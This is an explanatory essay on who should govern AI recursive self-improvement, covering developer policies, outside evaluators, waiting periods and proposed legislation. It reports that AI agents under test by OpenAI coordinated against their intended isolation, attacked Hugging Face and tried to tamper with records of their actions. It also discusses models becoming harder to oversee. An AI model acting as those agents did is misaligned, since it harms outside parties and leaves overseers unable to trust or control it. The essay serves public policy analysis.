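# Who should decide whether AI may improve itself: developers, governments, the public or an international body

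## What recursive self-improvement is and what there is to decide

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that each new system must in turn build one that is better than itself at AI research.

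Someone has to define what makes one AI system "better" than another. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, compares recursive self-improvement to a line of descent in The Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*. A current system produces a child, the child produces its own child, and so on. People might even let each new system refine the definition of "better", and after a few generations the descendants could differ a great deal from the original systems. Zittrain also sees the difficulty of defining improvement as a sign of how hard it is to start such a process at all.

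RSI comes in degrees. In assisted research, people do the work and AI helps with parts of it, as when engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, copied snippets of code from early chatbots. In automated AI research under human direction, AI systems do most of the engineering and experiments while people set the aims and judge the results. In full RSI, a model designs and builds its successor with no human involvement.

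Writers use the unqualified term for different parts of this range. Ord applies it to everything from mostly human work to work done wholly by AI, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses it only for the end point. The definition determines what a rule would cover. A ban on RSI in Anthropic's sense would not stop anything that any company has reported doing so far, whereas a ban in Ord's sense would outlaw routine work at every frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time.

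### One turn of the cycle

Researchers develop a new model by repeating the same steps many times: choosing a goal, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The changes they keep go into training the next model. By late 2026, AI did a much larger share of the work in some steps than in others.

People still chose the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) by type of research task. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at deciding what is worth working on.

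Writing code had shifted furthest to AI. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, and a long, clumsy solution counts for more than a short, elegant one. The 80% figure also needs care because it measures only who typed the code. An engineer who specifies a change, rejects two attempts and accepts the third has still done much of the thinking.

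AI models get striking results on experiments when someone else has set the target. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result is no reason to expect the same gain in real training runs. The results are mainly useful for comparing models.

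Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a looser assignment, an open problem in AI safety: roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best that they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, with about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of production size. Agents appear to work less independently in everyday use at OpenAI. Over six months, more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

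The evidence on judging results is thinner. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments when a colleague had made a wrong turn in a research session and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see the rest of the session, compared their suggestions with the human's move. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But the researchers had chosen these moments because the human had done badly. On 127 others where the human's move was strong, the grader preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

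The best outside evidence on the next step, training the successor, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and researchers in the autumn of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that they concluded AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

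### How fast the whole thing is moving

None of these figures measures the speed of the whole cycle, and the figures that seem to are often the weakest. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, users of the most capable internal model put it at around twelve times. METR (2026) had already objected in May to the weight that Anthropic's risk report placed on a staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Faster researchers also don't speed up the company proportionally, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times faster for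 overall AI progress to double.

METR's autumn assessment is better evidence, because it rests on the test scores of successive models, including unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had climbed nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's best estimate was a factor of 1.9, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but it considered both numbers quite uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, partly because the tests cover tasks that are easy to check. METR also found that Anthropic's staff were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

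OpenAI's best-known figure is that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as three days of research output, but the figure measures how long agents run, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

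*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that is perhaps the most direct measure of the shift from assisted to automated research. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that is even roughly right, the middle stage has begun. No one knows how far off full RSI is. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. But when Epoch AI tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something".

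According to Chan and colleagues, whether the acceleration would feed on itself depends on whether the research labour added by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as the easy ones run out. They express this balance as a number, r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress slows even after full automation; at 1, it continues at the same pace; above 1, it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Historical estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming no other bottleneck. That is a big assumption, because experiments may need ever more computing power, and a large training run can take three months or more.

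Ord argues that how explosive growth can be depends on the "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the loop. In the most extreme models, capability approaches infinity as a fixed date nears. This can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. A rule setting a minimum time between generations would therefore act on the variable that matters most for the worst case, though growth could still be very fast.

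### The choices

It is natural to picture the decision as a switch that somebody will one day throw. Chan and colleagues describe something else, a very rapid series of decisions to train and deploy more capable systems. Broken down, the choices that a developer has to make, or that somebody could make for it, are these:

1. Whether a newly trained model may do capability research at all, and how soon. This is a question about internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. A waiting period would bar a new model from improving later ones for a fixed time after its training.
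2. What the model may touch: which code, which networks, and whether it may launch a training run or only propose one.
3. How much computing power the work gets, and how much of that goes to safety research.
4. What a person must review before it takes effect, and whether another AI may stand in as the reviewer.
5. When the next training run starts, on what evidence that the current model behaves safely, and how large a jump in ability is acceptable.
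6. What halts a run in progress, who may halt it, and what has to be true before it resumes.

Deciding only one of these may achieve little. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power was not limited, and most of the work moved to other models. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

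The fourth choice shows how a company might reach full RSI without anyone deciding to. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic's own retrospective test found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. The fix is sensible, but each remaining human task will in turn look like the bottleneck as the work around it speeds up, and removing that task will look like a routine engineering decision.

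### What people hope for and what they fear

One argument for allowing AI to improve itself is that it could speed up research. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new manufacturing technologies forward by years or decades. OpenAI also argues that an automated AI researcher can do safety research, and might help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, considers the need for defences against other people's dangerous AI the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. It is less clear how soon most people would benefit. Anthropic concedes that greater intelligence would not shorten the decades needed to observe a drug's long-term effects.

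Some fear that people will lose control of AI as they do less of the work of improving it, because they will have fewer chances to notice faults and will lose the expertise to fix them. A model with aims its makers did not intend could pass them on to its successors, and Ord warns that a single such system might corrupt every later one. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. Oversight is already getting harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, and Pachocki reports that the company can depend on this less and less. Zittrain notes that sceptics think some of these arguments assume their conclusion, because they treat a superintelligence as able to outwit everyone "by definition". This objection is stronger against the most extreme scenarios than against the worry about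 oversight, which rests on measurements of existing models.

Concentrated power would be a danger even if the systems did exactly as they were told. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no one party can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. RSI could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Pachocki imagines a few people with a large computer doing what once took thousands of experts, who could have refused. The danger shrinks if the technology spreads quickly to rivals. A badly designed regulation could also concentrate power by letting a government slow every company except the one it favours.

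### The summer of 2026

Much of this was an argument about the future until July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the METR investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

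This was not a case of RSI, because the agents were taking a test rather than designing a successor. It alarmed people because it happened inside the research infrastructure of a company that was handing more and more of its research to agents. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls. It could have acted sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, and President Trump opposed it.

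The on-call staff were making the sixth choice on the list, which fell to them because nobody outside the company had a part in it. Whether that is acceptable is a question of legitimacy, which gives people bound by a decision reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Four candidates have a claim to decide. Frontier developers make nearly all of these choices today, within limits they have largely set themselves. National legislatures could make them by law or set up an agency to do so. The public could decide directly, by referendum or through a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Governments could also agree to leave the matter to an international body. The six choices could be divided among these candidates. A legislature might set the waiting period, for instance, and let the company decide which networks a model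 may access.

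## The case for leaving the decision to developers

The case for letting frontier developers keep making these decisions starts with their knowledge. Whether a new model is fit to work on its successor depends on how it behaved in training, what problems monitoring detected and which safeguards failed last time, and the people who know these things work at the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares itself to a large bank, where regulators station examiners because the bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. The comparison supports the claim that developers know the most, but it gives little support for letting them decide, because bank examiners answer to a regulator that can overrule the bank. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

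Good rules may also not exist yet. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI risk management was so immature that early regulation could be badly designed, and that the research needed to mature it might take decades. He wanted companies to publish rough commitments, then find and fix their flaws, much as they do with products. Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, asked governments to leave room for this kind of revision, not to stay out altogether.

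Companies can also stop quickly, without waiting for a court or an agency. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

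Amodei also argues that developers can influence one another by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast, which is to build carefully, succeed commercially, and make safety something on which companies compete. He calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how it works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

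There is some evidence that other companies and lawmakers follow a leading developer's example on safety. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, eleven other companies have adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and it is much less clear that rivals will copy a restraint that delays them by months. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic can only lead on safety in this way by also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes everyone else to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks the strategy has still reduced the overall risk.

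These arguments don't imply that companies should decide alone, and company leaders mostly reject that idea. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Their case is that developers should act while there is no adequate law. Others go further and want no central decider at all.

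### The case against any central decider

Computer scientist Jeff Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company focused on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that humanity will inevitably build such systems, so the people most worried about safety should be among the builders. He expects self-improving AI to cure diseases and create abundance, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks, which he calls tremendous. He also points out that self-improving methods can make AI safer. One method he cites, Rainbow Teaming, automatically generates varied prompts that expose a model's weaknesses so developers can fix them.

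The weakest step in Clune's argument is the claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. Even if somebody will build it eventually, it matters a great deal whether that happens in 2027 or 2040 and what safeguards exist by then, and most proposals for control concern timing and conditions. The argument also leaves each builder to judge how careful it is being, a problem that gets worse as the number of builders grows.

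A better argument against a single authority is that it would itself concentrate power. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names two major risks, loss of control and concentration of power, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. A single authority might reduce the first risk while adding to the second, whereas several competing companies at least check one another.

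The Trump administration's main worry is falling behind China. In early November, Trump accepted the idea of guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, such as a June executive order under which developers can give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Because the review is tied to release, it does not limit what a company does with a model internally.

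Some also fear that rules entrench the leading companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the attack but judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Even a well-meant rule can protect incumbents, however. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the engineering blog TechTrenches, argues that government testing, evaluators and waiting periods are overheads that a company that has just held an $81 billion share offering can bear far more easily than a challenger.

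Defenders of regulation reply that the laws spare small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their provisions to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute how much this helps them. The objection is stronger against audits, which cost money that challengers lack, than against a waiting period on models that advance the frontier, which would mainly delay whoever is in the lead.

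### How the companies decide now

The longest-standing control is the safety framework, a published policy on what a company will do as its models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, it included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

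On February 10 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that dropped that threshold. The remaining threshold is a model that could double the pace of AI progress, compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Williams and Freund explain that once a model reaches it, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which are not binding.

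Anthropic may already be near this line, since METR's autumn estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, although against a different baseline. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) proposed a much heavier response to a doubling. Companies would pause unless they had strong protections in place, including a responsible outside organisation that signs off on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. The paper also proposed a speed limit, with an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival.

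Anthropic needs no outsider's permission to proceed, and it can amend its policy whenever it likes. It put four versions into effect between February and May 2026. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Since April the trust has also been able to request outside review of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

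OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework*, concentrates on "severe" harms, which it defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman has acknowledged that such frameworks mainly address the deployment of finished models, which is a serious gap when a model can speed up research before anyone outside has heard of it. OpenAI therefore now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before some reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly. Altman described no outside approval, so OpenAI decides which runs need a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

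### Outsiders in the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a developer's systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish information that would help attackers or competitors, so it lets these evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

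Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

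The terms could easily have been worse. As late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports and said evaluators could disclose major redactions. Both companies still choose their own evaluators. TechTrenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its autumn assessment.

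METR's staff can warn the public that a training run looks dangerous, which is valuable, but they have no power to stop the run. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it, with some damage to its reputation.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his argument that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He said the period may grow, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

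In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI past the point where Anthropic could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 84 days, even assuming no progress during the waits. He also objects that Amodei recommends a longer period but won't adopt it unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

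The number of generations is a guess, but the 14-day wait looks short compared with the rest of the cycle. If a large training run takes three months, the wait adds at most about 15% to the time between models, and Anthropic can still use its older models for capability research during the wait. A minimum wait would matter more in the extreme case that Ord describes, where the cycle shrinks to days or less, but the company would then also have the strongest commercial reason to drop it.

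Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, and Anthropic can easily end it without asking anyone. The company also decides which work counts as capability research and which as safety work, and the two are often hard to tell apart. TechTrenches points out that Amodei's essay mentions no one who will check that Anthropic waits the 14 days, and no published log of which jobs used the new model.

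Anthropic also announced that day that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that over 100 more employees will follow. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time.

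Outsiders cannot check either date, but they have one reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company will decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to start.

### Who holds power inside Anthropic

"The company decides" can mean several different people. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes how the October filing divides power among them at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders have almost no control.

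The founders keep this voting majority even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. As few as three people could therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined.

The arrangement should appeal to anyone who wants developers to act with restraint, because ordinary shareholders can't punish a chief executive for postponing a valuable training run. But the founders would be equally secure if they decided to speed up. The trust is the main check on them, but its principal power, choosing directors, works slowly, and a company may have to make decisions in days. That power has no end date, though the company's rules allow it to be amended. The public bears much of the risk but has no say in choosing the founders or directing the trust.

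### OpenAI's call for limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They also wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They warned that people might be unable to control a system that far exceeded human understanding, even if it did what its makers intended.

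They suggested assessing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and by other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model. Perplexity is hard to fake and improves fairly smoothly, but companies would have to test their models on the same text for the scores to be comparable. It is also a poor measure of the skills a model picks up later through reinforcement learning, so much would depend on the other evaluations.

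OpenAI did not say who would set these limits. Its post contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote on X that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, but he did not describe how society would decide. Pachocki's earlier call for developers to agree on shared measures and thresholds comes closest to a procedure. In practice, the companies would therefore write the first limits themselves.

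OpenAI was once more specific. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly rate of growth in AI capability, with the backing of a new organisation. OpenAI also expected the world to need an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, responds that Altman runs one of the few companies that could slow AI progress down. OpenAI answers that it did. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. This is a fair point about competition, but in making it OpenAI also admits that its willingness to stop depends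 partly on what its rivals do.

### Promises and what became of them

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause alone if necessary. Anthropic removed that language when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

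The promise had always been weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. This was also not the first commitment the company had dropped. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under its third safety level without first fully defining the fourth, which it had originally promised to do. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had published its revisions.

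Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not have kept. Anthropic has since said that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it halted some training in the summer and postponed pretraining in the autumn. Dropping the commitment therefore did not end restraint, but it means that nobody outside the company can predict when Anthropic will pause or for how long.

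Critics judged the developers more by their general direction than by their pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call to slow down, and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites reporting that OpenAI also kept releasing advanced models. Altman had said from the start that pacing did not mean stopping.

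On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the central charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February rewrite. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. This range shows how widely distrust of the company has spread, but people with such different aims are unlikely to agree on who should decide instead. Amodei defends his record by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and cites Claude Mythos, which the company held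 back from February to June. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

The case for developers rests on what insiders know, so the most awkward evidence for the companies comes from their own staff. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Axios gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how common either view is.

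OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back. Internal use is the greater worry for self-improvement because a model that is never released to the public can still help build its successor.

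## The case for national law

Unlike a company's own safety policy, a statute binds every company in the country, including those that have made no safety commitments. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's argument that compliance has to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company ignoring the rules could endanger the public. A law would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite their rivals as a reason not to restrain themselves much further on their own, and that reason weakens if the rivals have to slow down too.

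Competitors can't easily get the same result by agreement, because agreeing to hold back products may break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. A July 2026 bill from Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) and members of both parties would let companies agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they first gave written notice. Companies that wanted to slow down together might therefore need Congress to act first.

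Legislators can also claim a mandate that no chief executive has, because voters choose them and can remove them. In one exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll supports Congress's right to decide more than it supports any particular decision, because the question combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on whether a model should train its successor.

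### Who decides under each design

The lightest kind of national law is a disclosure requirement. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, argues for one in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Ball doubts that officials could write standards for automated AI research that improve on what developers already do, and thinks trying would probably make safety worse. He would leave the decisions with the companies for now, but he doesn't want the public to take their word for what they do. His model is financial auditing, in which the law makes companies publish accounts, private firms check them, and a public regulator oversees the system. He estimates that audit fees average less than 0.10% of a listed company's revenue. Audits of this kind would catch a developer that broke its own safety plan, but not one whose plan was reckless to begin with.

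A statutory waiting period moves one decision from the company to the legislature. Because the rule is set in advance, it applies without anyone first having to judge whether a particular model is safe.

Under prior approval, an official or a licensed assessor has to make that judgment before the company may proceed. Amodei proposed something close to this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, taking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment. By November, according to Diario TI, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well, which would give them power over RSI inside a company.

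The last design caps the growth of a model's capabilities but lets the company choose how to develop it. In Amodei's version, an agency sets capability thresholds, and a company may not train or deploy a model that passes one without matching gains in safety. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, as the agency, but proposes no values for the thresholds. There is also no agreed scale for setting them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists metrics for recursive self-improvement (RSI) among the tools that do not yet exist.

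### Amodei's waiting period, applied to one model

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1, and the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Under the wording that Häggström quotes from Amodei's essay, the company could not use this model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for 60 to 90 days. The wait would end on April 30 if Congress chose 60 days, or on May 30 if it chose 90. Until then, the model presumably could not write training code for its successor, design experiments for it or produce its training data.

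The rule forbids only using the newest model to make a better one. Safety work is exempt, so the company could still use the new model to find security holes or test ways of monitoring AI. The waiting period would not stop the company from selling access to the model, although Amodei's separate testing rules might. Researchers could also keep improving the successor with help from older models, and could even start training it on March 2.

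A "qualified agency" could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei gives no maximum, and in the passage Häggström quotes he does not say what evidence the agency would need. His wording does not allow the agency to shorten the wait, so only Congress could do so.

Like Anthropic's voluntary wait, the rule would have the most effect if the research cycle became very short. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Over the six generations that Häggström supposes, the statutory wait would add 360 to 540 days, compared with 84 days for the voluntary one.

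A mandatory wait would do much less at the current pace, when months pass between models anyway. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, says the proposed waits are "too fast" and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The law would also be hard to draft. A company might avoid the wait by training a series of models, each slightly too weak to count as "significantly" more capable than the last. Congress would have to define when the wait begins, since developers can keep improving a model with reinforcement learning long after they begin using it. It would also have to separate safety work from capability research, which is no easier for a legislature than for a company.

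### Two plans from outside the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Two research groups then tried to work out what the government should do domestically.

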